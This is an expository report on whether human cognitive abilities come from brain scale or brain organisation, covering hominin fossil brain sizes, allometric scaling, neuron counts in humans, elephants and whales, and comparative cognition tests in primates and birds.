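# Brain scale and brain organisation in human and primate cognition, and what they imply for scaling intelligence

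## The question and how brains are compared

The adult human brain weighs about 1,350 g. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) gives 420 g for a chimpanzee's and 95 g for a rhesus macaque's. Humans also talk, do mathematics and build on the knowledge of earlier generations in ways that no other ape does. Researchers who study human brain evolution often try to connect these abilities to the difference in brain size. Some think the amount of tissue explains the abilities, and that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Others think it is also built differently.

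A chimpanzee's brain has 4.4 times the mass of a macaque's, while a human's has only 3.2 times the mass of a chimpanzee's. Yet language appears with the second, proportionally smaller increase. In grams, the second increase is the larger one, at 930 g compared with 325 g. How surprising this seems depends on whether one expects abilities to follow the ratio between brain masses or the difference.

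### How hominin brains grew

In Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*, Chet Sherwood, an anthropologist at George Washington University, dates the split between the human line and that of chimpanzees and bonobos to about six million years ago. The oldest fossil that may belong to the human line, *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* from Chad, is closer to seven million years old. Humans and their extinct relatives since the split are called hominins. The brains of extinct hominins did not fossilise, but some of their braincases did, and the volume inside a braincase (the endocranial volume) closely approximates brain size.

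*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) tabulates these volumes by species. *Sahelanthropus* had 360–370 ml, less than the living chimpanzee average of 405 ml. *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the "Lucy" skeleton, lived between 3.9 and 3.0 million years ago and averaged 446 ml. *Homo erectus* averaged 959 ml, Neanderthals averaged 1,415 ml, and people today average 1,330 ml. So hominins had roughly ape-sized brains for the first half of their history, and nearly all of the threefold growth came in the last three million years.

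Researchers disagree about the pace at which hominin brains grew. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped specimens into 100,000-year bins and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and again from 0.7 million years ago, each after a long standstill. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, grouped 285 fossil skulls by species instead. They found that brains grew within each species over its lifetime, faster in later species, and they reject the view that growth came in short bursts between standstills. Both analyses support an overall increase, and their conflict over its pace may be partly due to the different ways they group the fossils.

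Brain size and behaviour are only loosely linked in human evolution, which is a bigger problem for a simple account of brain size and intelligence. Tattersall and colleagues point out that some australopith made stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, something no living ape does in the wild. Its brain was barely larger than an ape's, and australopith brains did not grow afterwards. Human brains have also shrunk by about a tenth since the Pleistocene (the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago), when those of *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 ml. Tattersall and colleagues conclude that modern thought was a departure from the trend towards bigger brains rather than its culmination. Stone tools and skulls preserve little of what their owners could do, so they are limited evidence for so broad a conclusion, but they do show a mismatch between brain size and behaviour.

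### Scale and organisation

In this report, *scale* is how much neural tissue a brain has, measured by volume or, better, by its number of neurons (nerve cells). *Organisation* is how a brain of a given scale is built: the relative sizes of its regions, their connections, and the properties of its cells.

If scale alone explains human abilities, then a primate brain enlarged to human size by the ordinary primate rules should have those abilities, and anatomists should keep finding that the human brain follows those rules. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel is the best-known defender of this view, which she states in the title of her paper *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012). Interviewed for *Brain Evolution* (Wnuk, 2015), she argued that adding neurons to the cortex makes room for new patterns of connection and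 new functions, and that this is the simplest explanation of what humans can do.

If organisation matters, human brains should depart from the primate rules in ways that affect cognition. Sherwood supports this view in his *Scientific American* article, writing that the regions for higher cognition have grown especially large in humans and that some of the long-range connections among them are more numerous. He also told Wnuk that brain size cannot be the only explanation, because people with bigger brains are no better at language or at understanding other minds. This last argument is weaker than it sounds. Human brain volumes in the table of Tattersall and colleagues range from 1,250 to 1,730 ml, and the lack of an effect across that range is weak evidence about the difference between 400 ml and 1,300 ml.

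Both explanations could be partly right. They are hard to tell apart because the proportions of a brain's parts change as the whole gets bigger. A list of differences between human and chimpanzee brains therefore can't distinguish the explanations unless we know which differences would appear in any primate brain of human size.

### The parts of the brain

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which supports perception, planning and language. In mammals, nearly all of it is six-layered tissue called neocortex, and many comparative studies measure only the neocortex. According to Hofman's figures, the cortex and the fibres beneath it make up about 40% of a mouse's brain and about 80% of a human's.

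A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a single fibre, called an axon, to contact points with other neurons, called synapses. Grey matter consists mainly of cell bodies and local connections. White matter consists mainly of long-distance axons, many of them coated in myelin, a pale fatty substance that speeds the signal.

Anatomists divide each half of the cortex into a frontal lobe, a parietal lobe behind it at the top, a temporal lobe at the side and an occipital lobe at the back. The primary visual cortex in the occipital lobe receives signals from the eyes, and the motor cortex at the rear of the frontal lobe controls the muscles. Areas that are neither primarily sensory nor motor are called association cortex, and they combine information from other areas. They include the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe ahead of the motor areas,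 which is involved in planning and control. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* notes that two areas important for language, Broca's area in the frontal lobe and Wernicke's area towards the back of the temporal lobe, have counterparts in other primates. This makes it unlikely that a wholly new brain structure sets humans apart.

Deeper in the brain, the thalamus relays signals to the cortex, the striatum has a role in reward and habit, and the hippocampus is important for memory. The cerebellum sits beneath the back of the cortex and makes up about 10–15% of brain mass across mammals. Hofman cites clinical and experimental evidence that it contributes to cognition as well as to movement, which neurologists long regarded as its role.

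### Allometry, and two senses of "larger"

Allometry is the regular way in which one part changes in size as another changes. Biologists usually write it as

y = a·x^b

where x might be the volume of the whole brain and y the volume of one region. The constant a sets the general level and the exponent b sets how fast the region grows. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line with slope b. This is why comparative studies plot their data on logarithmic axes.

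The region's share of the brain is y/x = a·x^(b−1). As brains get bigger, this share stays the same if b = 1, rises if b is above 1, and falls if b is below 1. Hofman's measurements of monkeys, apes and humans give a slope of 0.985 for grey matter and 1.241 for white matter. Doubling the brain therefore almost doubles the grey matter but multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in humans. Most of that difference comes with size, but someone who compared only those two species might conclude that evolution had rewired the human brain.

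An invented case shows what follows. Suppose that across primates some region obeys y = 0.04·x^1.2, with volumes in millilitres, and that there are five species:

| Invented species | Brain | Region | Share of brain | Region predicted by the line | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Ape | 400 | 53 | 13% | 53 | 1.00 |
| Big-brained A | 1,200 | 198 | 17% | 198 | 1.00 |
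| Big-brained B | 1,200 | 250 | 21% | 198 | 1.26 |
| Big-brained C | 1,200 | 170 | 14% | 198 | 0.86 |

The fourth column is *proportional size*, the share of the brain that a region occupies. The last is *relative size*, the region's size compared with what the allometric line predicts for that species. The region takes up a larger share of the brain in species A than in the ape, but A lies exactly on the line, so brain growth alone accounts for the difference. Only B's region is larger than predicted, which is the kind of enlargement that would count as a difference in organisation. C's region is smaller than predicted for a primate of its brain size, even though its share of the brain is still larger than the ape's.

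For this reason Barton and Montgomery (2018), in *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, say proportional size is often a misleading guide to function. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, add that shares which differ only because of allometry may be functionally equivalent, because the bigger brain may need the bigger share just to do the same job. When a region's size falls on the allometric line, it isn't evidence that selection favoured that region over the rest of the brain. But "may" is justified, because the extra tissue could still be useful, as a defender of scale would expect.

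Relative size is also a problematic measure, because it depends on which species are used to fit the line and what is plotted on the x-axis. For example, DeCasien and colleagues warn that when a region makes up a large part of the whole, plotting it against the whole pulls the fitted slope towards 1, since the region is partly compared with itself. Because of choices like these, researchers still disagree about whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than expected.

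### Brain size and body size

A sperm whale's brain can reach 9,200 g, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, so humans do not have the heaviest brains. Dividing by body mass does not put humans first either, because small animals have relatively large brains. A mouse has about the same brain-to-body ratio as a person.

In 1973 Harry Jerison proposed the *encephalisation quotient*, or EQ, as a remedy. EQ is a species' actual brain mass divided by the brain mass that the allometric line predicts for a mammal of its body mass. The idea is that running a body takes a certain amount of brain, and any surplus is available for processing information. The human EQ is about seven, so a typical mammal of human weight would have a brain of about 190 g. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists EQs of 2.2–2.5 for chimpanzees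 and 1.4–1.7 for gorillas.

EQ ranks humans first but gets some other species in the wrong order. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchins, small monkeys of Central and South America, have higher EQs than gorillas but lesser cognitive abilities. The same review notes that the human EQ drops from seven to three when expected brain size is calculated from other primates instead of mammals in general. A species can also have a high EQ without its brain having grown. DeCasien and colleagues explain that marmosets and tamarins have high EQs because their bodies shrank faster than their brains did.

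Theorists have argued for decades over whether the line relating brain mass to body mass should have an exponent of 0.67, based on the geometry of surfaces, or 0.75, based on the scaling of metabolic costs. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted data from 1,504 mammals and found that no single exponent works, because the relationship is curved even on logarithmic axes, with brain mass rising more and more slowly as animals get bigger. A straight line therefore predicts too large a brain for big species and makes their actual brains look small, which may partly explain why gorillas score so badly. Van Schaik, Triki and colleagues (2021), in *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, would drop the quotient and correct for body size using differences among individuals of the same species.

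Human brains are still unusually large. After accounting for the curve, Venditti and colleagues find that relative brain mass changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals on the branch leading to humans. Body size matters little when comparing humans with chimpanzees, which weigh 30–60 kg, not far from many people, so the threefold difference in brain size holds without any correction.

### Why species are not independent data points

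A regression through fifty species usually rests on fewer than fifty independent pieces of evidence. If ten species of macaque all have a large brain and a varied diet, they may have inherited both from one ancestor. In that case the pairing arose once, and the ten points are closer to one observation than to ten. An ordinary regression gives each point full weight, so it can produce a firm relationship that rests on one or two events in the distant past.

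Phylogenetic regression uses the family tree to correct for this. In the most common form, phylogenetic generalised least squares, the analyst supplies a table of how similar each pair of species is expected to be given their shared ancestry. The entry for humans and chimpanzees is high, because their lineages split only about six million years ago, and the entry for humans and lemurs is low. The calculation then gives less weight to points that mostly duplicate information from a close relative. This can change the slope of the line, and therefore whether a species lies above or below it.

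The correction is only as reliable as the model behind it. In the fossil data of Püschel and colleagues, for example, a standard phylogenetic regression gives a misleading answer because it mixes growth within species with differences between them. No such regression can establish that a correlation is causal. Where they can, biologists address this by studying traits that evolved independently in several lineages, since each lineage provides a separate test. Human language arose in only one lineage, along with a tripling of brain size and many other changes, so regression alone cannot identify which of them was responsible.

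## How many neurons a human brain has for its size

Two brains of equal mass can hold very different numbers of neurons, so explaining human abilities by scale requires a neuron count as well as brain mass. The usual figure for humans was once 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists. Most thought the number was well established, but none could name the study it came from. She knew of no direct count of a whole human brain before 2009.

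### Counting nuclei in a suspension

The standard way to count brain cells is stereology. The anatomist cuts the tissue into thin slices, counts the cells inside small frames placed on some of the slices, and scales the count up to the volume of the whole region. Neurons are much denser in some places than in others, so the estimate can depend on the number and position of the frames.

In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published the *isotropic fractionator* ("isotropic" means the same in every direction), a method that gets rid of the unevenness by destroying the tissue. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used it in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut the preserved brain into blocks, weighed each block and ground it up in detergent. According to *All brains are made of this*, the detergent breaks the outer membranes of the cells but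 leaves the nuclei intact. Each cell is assumed to have one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells.

The team then added a dye that makes DNA glow, recorded the volume of the liquid and shook it until the nuclei were evenly spread. They counted the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope, which gave the number per millilitre. To find the share that came from neurons, they treated another sample with an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei for it. The estimate for each block is then

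neurons = nuclei per ml × volume in ml × share of nuclei with NeuN

Suppose a block yields 100 ml of liquid, and samples of 0.0001 ml contain 100 nuclei on average. The liquid then has a million nuclei per millilitre, so the block contained 100 million cells. If 40% of the nuclei carry NeuN, 40 million of those cells were neurons.

The standard deviation among the four samples was typically below 10% of their mean. Checking 500 nuclei adds further error, since a true share of 40% could easily come out as 37% or 43%. Adding up many blocks, such as the 148 from one half of the whale's cortex, reduces random errors like these but not errors that go the same way in every block. Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that some types of neuron do not make NeuN, and that differences in dissection, dehydration or the delay after death could shift a whole set of results.

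### Is it really 86 billion?

In 2009 Azevedo, Carvalho, Herculano-Houzel, Lent and colleagues used the method on the brains of four men without cognitive impairment who had died between the ages of 50 and 71. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and about 85 billion other cells. The cerebral cortex had 16 billion of the neurons, the cerebellum had 69 billion, and the rest of the brain had only about a billion.

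Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, points out that four brains is a very small sample. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of four gives a standard error of about 4 billion neurons. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, so the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

Lent's group later counted the neurons of five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 g compared with 1,509 g in the earlier count. Scaling their neuron count up in proportion to brain mass would give 79 billion and remove much of the gap. But among the five women, neuron number did not follow brain mass, and the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. Goriely concludes that nobody yet knows the human average.

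Lent (2025) defends the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. In another reply, Christopher von Bartheld pools all nine brains and gets 76 billion, according to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2026). The 86 billion figure is best read as the average of four men. The pooled figure seems more sensible for people in general, although nine brains is still a small sample.

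### The rodent rule and the primate rule

Herculano-Houzel's group had already counted neurons in rodents and in other primates. For each group of species they fitted an allometric line, M = a·N^b, where M is mass and N the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel gives these exponents:

| Exponent b | Rodents | Primates, without humans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.550 | 1.056 |
| Cerebral cortex | 1.744 | 1.077 |
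| Cerebellum | 1.372 | 0.990 |

A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times heavier (10^1.55) and a primate brain about 11 times heavier. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues had reported the primate result earlier, in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (2007). If brain mass M grows in proportion to N^b, where N is the number of neurons, then neuron density, N/M, changes in proportion to N^(1−b). The same tenfold increase therefore leaves a rodent brain with about 28% of its former density and a primate brain with about 88%.

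The other cells of the brain, mostly glia (supporting cells) and the cells of blood vessels, stay at nearly the same density in all the mammals the group has examined. Herculano-Houzel infers that neurons are less densely packed in larger rodent brains because each neuron, including its dendrites and axon, is bigger. Primate neurons mostly don't grow with brain size in this way. A capuchin monkey has a 52 g brain with 3.7 billion neurons, while a capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion. The monkey's cortex has about four times as many neurons as the capybara's.

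Under the rodent rule, a 1.5 kg brain would have 12 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, 7.2 times as many, so a rodent-type brain with that number would weigh about 21 times as much (7.2^1.55), or over 30 kg. Herculano-Houzel's own figure is 35 kg, nearly four times the weight of the heaviest sperm whale brain. Under the primate rule, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 1.4 kg.

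The 35 kg estimate is uncertain because it extends the rodent line to a brain more than 400 times heavier than a capybara's. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use a newer line for non-primate mammals, with an exponent of 1.291 for the whole brain. On that line, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh roughly 7 kg. The difference from humans remains much larger in the cortex, where their exponent is 1.576. A non-primate cortex with 16 billion neurons would weigh about 20 kg, compared with 1.2 kg in humans.

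### Where humans fall on the primate line

The group fitted the line to other primates, leaving humans out, and then calculated what a generic primate brain of 1.5 kg should contain. If human data had helped set the slope, the line would be a poor test of the human brain.

| | Predicted by the primate line | Counted in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, whole brain | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons, cerebral cortex | 25 billion | 16 billion |
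| Neurons, cerebellum | 61 billion | 69 billion |
| Other cells, whole brain | 112 billion | 85 billion |

The total is only 8% below the prediction, which is the main evidence for calling the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. The lower counts in women do not overturn this conclusion. The nine brains averaged about 1,390 g, for which the same line predicts about 86 billion neurons, so the pooled average of 76 billion is about 12% below the prediction.

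The cortex fits the line less well. Its 16 billion neurons are 36% fewer than predicted, a gap Herculano-Houzel describes as "slightly below expectations". Part of the gap arises because the human cortex weighs 1,233 g, while the line predicts 1,412 g for a brain of that size. But even for a cortex of 1,233 g, the line predicts about 22 billion neurons, so around a quarter are still missing. This shortfall is hard to see in the total for the whole brain because four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which has slightly more than predicted. A quarter is a small departure on a graph covering several orders of magnitude, and no larger than the differences between individual people, but the cortex is the part of the brain that matters most to the argument.

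Herculano-Houzel answers those who stress the size of the human cortex by pointing to its share of the brain's neurons. The cortex makes up 82% of human brain mass but holds only 19% of the neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Humans, like most mammals, have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. On this measure, evolution did not favour the human cortex at the expense of the cerebellum.

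Great apes were not among the species used to fit the line either. The largest brains in the sample belonged to monkeys, so the line must be extrapolated about tenfold or more in mass to reach humans, and the apes fall within that extrapolated range. As a partial check, the group counted cells in the cerebella of orangutans and one gorilla and used the counts to predict the sizes of the cerebellum and cortex. The predictions matched the actual sizes, which is encouraging, but the check did not include a cell count for a whole ape brain. The figures of 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla in Herculano-Houzel's 2012 paper are predictions from the rule.

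The same paper applies the rule to fossil braincases and gives 27–35 billion neurons for australopiths, 62 billion for *Homo erectus* and 76–90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. If these figures are right, the australopiths that made stone tools had about as many neurons as living apes. But the figures assume that extinct hominins followed the primate rule, so they can't be evidence that those hominins did.

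### Elephants and whales

If neuron number matters more than brain mass, species with heavier brains than ours should have fewer neurons. Herculano-Houzel predicted in 2012 that humans had more neurons than any other animal. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) reported in *The elephant brain in numbers* that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number.

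In 2009 she had calculated that an elephant brain would have 23 billion neurons under the rodent rule and 241 billion under the primate rule. The actual total was close to the primate prediction, but only because 251 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, about 45 for every neuron in the cortex. The cortex had only about 5.6 billion, closer to the 3 billion predicted by the rodent rule than to the 62 billion predicted by the primate rule.

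This table keeps the whole brain and the cortex apart. "Counted" means by the fractionator, and "predicted" means calculated from a scaling rule.

| Species | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion, counted (four brains) | 16 billion, counted |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion, predicted | 7.7 billion, predicted |
| Gorilla | 33 billion, predicted | about 8 billion, predicted |
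| African elephant | 257 billion, counted (one brain) | 5.6 billion, counted |
| Minke whale | 57.5 billion, counted (half of one brain, doubled) | 3.2 billion, counted |
| Pilot whale | – | about 3 billion, predicted |
| Killer whale | – | about 5 billion, predicted |

The chimpanzee's cortical figure comes from applying the primate equation used by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues to a 420 g brain. The figures for pilot whales and killer whales, which are large dolphins, rest on the rule for hoofed mammals and their relatives, a group that includes whales. The minke whale fits that rule well, but one minke whale is weak evidence that all dolphins do.

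Among the species in the table, humans have the most neurons in the cortex but not in the whole brain. Any argument that human abilities come from neuron number therefore has to be about cortical neurons. This restriction is not arbitrary, given what the cortex does, and Herculano-Houzel had referred to "relevant cortical areas" as early as 2009. But the elephant has more neurons in total than humans do, which rules out the simpler and stronger claim that the animal with the most neurons has the most advanced mind.

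### The disagreement with stereology

Stereology gives higher counts than the fractionator. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reviews a study of 94 Danish brains that found about 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men. Other stereological counts of the human cortex go up to 26 billion. In the cerebellum, stereologists found 109 billion granule cells, a type of small neuron, while the fractionator gives 69 billion neurons of all kinds. Adding the stereological counts together would give a human total of more than 120 billion neurons.

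For whales and dolphins, the two methods give very different counts. Stereologists had estimated 12.8 billion neurons in the minke whale's cortex, four times the fractionator count, and over 37 billion in the pilot whale's, more than twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure is right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons, and the argument from neuron number is seriously weakened.

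Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high neuron count in the earlier minke whale study to undersampling. That study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which they estimate at less than one neuron per frame. They also point out that the two methods roughly agree on the whale's glia, which are far more common and so easier to sample. This explanation seems incomplete, because undersampling makes an estimate erratic but not necessarily too high, and the stereological figures for the minke whale, the porpoise and the pilot whale are all high. Perhaps the frames also missed the sparser parts of the cortex. The fractionator figures for whales are still better supported, because the method covers all of the tissue and because the two methods agreed in side-by-side tests when the stereologist sampled enough.

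The human gap is much smaller and may partly reflect which people were counted. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with average cortical counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and individuals within each study differed by about a factor of two. The 16 billion figure comes from four men, who could easily be unrepresentative. The Danish sample is far larger, which is a reason to keep an open mind about that figure.

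### Does the human cortex have a lower density?

Rapaka, Saniotis and colleagues (2025) state in *Are Oligodendrocytes the Culprits or Victims in Alzheimer's Disease* that human brains are about three times as big as chimpanzee brains but have only twice as many cortical neurons. They conclude that neuron density in the human cortex is about two-thirds of the chimpanzee's.

This comparison, which a review about the cells that make myelin cites in passing, may add less than it appears to. Dividing the 16 billion neurons counted in humans by the 7.7 billion predicted for chimpanzees gives 2.1. The primate equation predicts 25 billion for humans, which would make the ratio 3.3. If the chimpanzee number behind the review's claim is itself a prediction, the "two-thirds" just restates that humans have 16 billion neurons instead of the predicted 25 billion.

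Stereology offers a more independent check. Walløe and colleagues list 2.8 billion neocortical neurons for a rhesus macaque with a brain of 80–100 g. Humans have about 15 times the macaque's brain mass but only 7.5 times its neocortical neurons, whereas the primate equation predicts about 12 times. The two methods give different absolute numbers, but both suggest that neurons are sparser in the human cortex than a constant primate density would imply. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from so few species and brains.

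What fills the extra space is less clear. Rapaka and colleagues say it is mostly glia. But by fractionator counts, the whole human brain has fewer non-neuronal cells than the primate line predicts, which is hard to reconcile with a large surplus of glia. Human neurons might have longer branches. Long-distance fibres might also take up the space, since the "cortex" in these counts includes the white matter beneath it.

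### From the count to cognition

"A scaled-up primate brain" is thus a good description of the total number of neurons and a rougher one of the number in the cortex. It does not describe how those neurons connect or how they are divided among cortical areas. Herculano-Houzel counted neurons only in large divisions of the brain, and she acknowledges that her view leaves room for changes in the size of particular areas or in prefrontal white matter.

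She links neuron count to cognition through brain size. Among non-human primates, absolute brain size predicts performance in cognitive tests better than relative size does, and it rises in proportion to neuron number, so she finds it "tempting to infer" that neuron number determines ability. But because brain size and neuron number rise together in primates, primate data cannot show which of them matters. The number of synapses probably rises with brain size too.

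She compares species from different orders to test the candidate explanations separately. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 g, and the little evidence available suggests that synapse density is much the same across species. If so, the two animals have similar numbers of synapses, and synapse number can't explain why the chimpanzee is more capable, but neuron number might. However, cows and chimpanzees also differ in how their brains are organised, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of neuron number.

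Even a perfect fit to the primate line would show only that the human brain has an ordinary number of neurons for a primate brain of its size. That would remove one reason to look for something special in the human brain, but it would not show that the number of neurons produces language. Herculano-Houzel suggests that a threefold increase in neurons could lead to abilities no ape has because neurons work in combination, so ability could grow much faster than their number, perhaps with a threshold at some point. This is possible, but the neuron counts don't test it.

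Differences among people make the simple version of Herculano-Houzel's view harder to believe. The 94 Danish brains ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion neocortical neurons. Some of that spread must be counting error, but the highest count is 2.2 times the lowest, about the same as the estimated ratio between the average human cortex and a chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel warns against applying rules that hold across species to individuals, whose brains may vary for other reasons, such as the number and pattern of their synapses. If she is right, a person near the bottom of the range has a fully human mind with less than half as many cortical neurons as a person near the top, so the number alone can't be what makes the mind human.

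## Whether larger brains predict better cognition across species

Humans and chimpanzees differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show which difference matters. Researchers can learn more by comparing many species. They give the same problems to lemurs, monkeys, apes and sometimes birds, rank the species by score, and check which measure of the brain best matches the ranking. If scale is what matters, species with more brain tissue or more neurons should score higher, even when their brains are organised differently.

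### Ranking the primates

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) ranked non-human primates by pooling earlier experiments on nine types of task, such as getting through a maze or working out a tangle of strings. The ranking covered 24 genera (groups of closely related species), according to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*. Procedures differed among laboratories, so the team grouped similar studies together. They then fitted a statistical model to see whether the same genera did well across the tasks.

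Some genera did better than others overall, with great apes at the top and lemurs near the bottom, but none stood out on a particular type of task. Deaner and colleagues concluded that primates differ in some "domain-general" ability, one that helps with many kinds of problem.

A year later Deaner's team tested how well eight measures of brain size predicted this ability. According to the university's announcement, *Bigger is smarter* (2007), overall size predicted it well, and the measures that corrected for body size did not. The researchers were surprised that the size of the whole brain predicted it as well as the size of the neocortex did. Perhaps they should have expected this, because the neocortex makes up most of a monkey's or ape's brain. The two measures are therefore nearly the same, and a few dozen genera are unlikely to show which one predicts better.

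Field observations give a loosely similar ranking. In 2011 Reader, Hager and Laland went through more than 4,000 articles and counted reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or protected food) in 62 primate species. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, report that one factor accounted for 65% of the variation in these counts. It correlated at 0.48 with Deaner's laboratory scores, so the two rankings share about a quarter of their variance. The field factor also rose with brain volume, neocortex volume, body mass and brain volume corrected for body mass. These results support a link between brains and behaviour but do not favour absolute brain size over relative size.

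Deaner himself doubted that researchers should ignore body size altogether. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than humans, and men generally have bigger brains than women with no consistent difference in IQ. He thought that bigger bodies need some extra brain, but much less than the usual corrections imply. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the correction by comparing males and females in primate species whose sexes differ greatly in size, and arrives at an exponent of about 0.27. With that exponent, an animal with twice the body mass would need a brain 21% larger for the same cognitive ability, compared with 68% larger for an exponent of 0.75. Brain sizes corrected with the smaller exponent matched the results of cognitive studies better than the encephalisation quotient did.

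### Self-control in 36 species

The best-known test outside primates is a 2014 experiment by MacLean and colleagues on 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes its two tasks. In the first, A-not-B, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another. The animal fails if it searches the old place. In the second, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent one, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

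Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, although the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain in the sample, did very badly. Social group size was a poor predictor.

In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, a Nautilus excerpt from her book *The Human Advantage*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that the elephants failed the self-control test because they may have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which self-control depends on. Their whole cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. This is plausible, but the count comes from an African elephant, the test used Asian elephants, and nobody in either study counted prefrontal neurons. A low encephalisation quotient could also explain the failure, since Herculano-Houzel and colleagues give the African elephant a quotient of only 1.3, similar to a camel's. She also admits that the elephants may not have cared about the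 food.

She also uses the elephant to rule out the cerebellum as the source of human abilities, since elephants have far more neurons there than people do. This assumes that elephants are less capable than people. Few would dispute that, but it doesn't follow from the neuron counts. Her argument also leaves open whether the cerebellum contributes to cognition once the cortex has enough neurons.

More generally, the two tasks may not measure self-control, or even the same thing as each other. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the 2014 data along with several other primate datasets. They compared scores on tasks that researchers had described as tests of inhibition and found few signs that the same species did well on all of them. One group's reach-around tasks correlated at −0.56 with the cylinder task, which is also a reach-around task.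 These correlations rest on four to seven species, too few to detect a moderate relationship, so they give reason to doubt that the tasks measure the same thing but don't show that the tasks are unrelated.

The same reanalysis suggests that the effect of brain size is narrower. Only anthropoids (monkeys, apes and humans) clearly beat chance on the A-not-B task. The correlation between brain size and score was significant among anthropoids (p < 0.01) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). A relationship that appeared to hold across 36 species may therefore hold mainly for monkeys and apes. However, the other groups were small. Dunbar and Shultz's statistics for the A-not-B task imply three bird species and one rodent. Also, rodents and carnivores did about as well as anthropoids on the cylinder task.

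Dunbar and Shultz attribute the anthropoids' success to the frontal pole, a region at the very front of the brain that other mammals seem to lack. If they are right, brain organisation matters here as well as size.

The 2014 team linked self-control to a broad diet. Dunbar and Shultz used the same A-not-B scores and linked it to living in large groups that have to stay together while they travel. Since the two teams drew such different conclusions from the same scores, we can't learn very much from those scores about what self-control is for.

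### Birds as a test of a different design

Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago. Birds have no six-layered neocortex, and the neurons in the corresponding part of their brain, the pallium, are grouped in clusters. Birds therefore offer a natural test of whether a brain needs the primate design to do what primates do.

Parrots and songbirds have small brains, but Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species in 2016 and found that these two groups have about twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Songbirds include corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) lists two parrots from that study beside two monkeys with similar neuron totals. The last column gives the number of neurons per unit of brain mass.

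| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 g | 3.2 billion | 106 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 g | 3.1 billion | 150 million |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 g | 1.5 billion | 96 million |
| Grey parrot | 8.8 g | 1.6 billion | 182 million |

Three corvid species performed about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having much smaller brains (Kabadayi, Taylor, von Bayern and Osvath, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*). Absolute brain size still predicted scores among birds, although birds as a group matched primates with much larger brains (Chappell, 2016, *Bird brains*). These results fit a rule in which larger brains perform better within one type of brain, but the relationship between brain mass and performance differs from one type to another.

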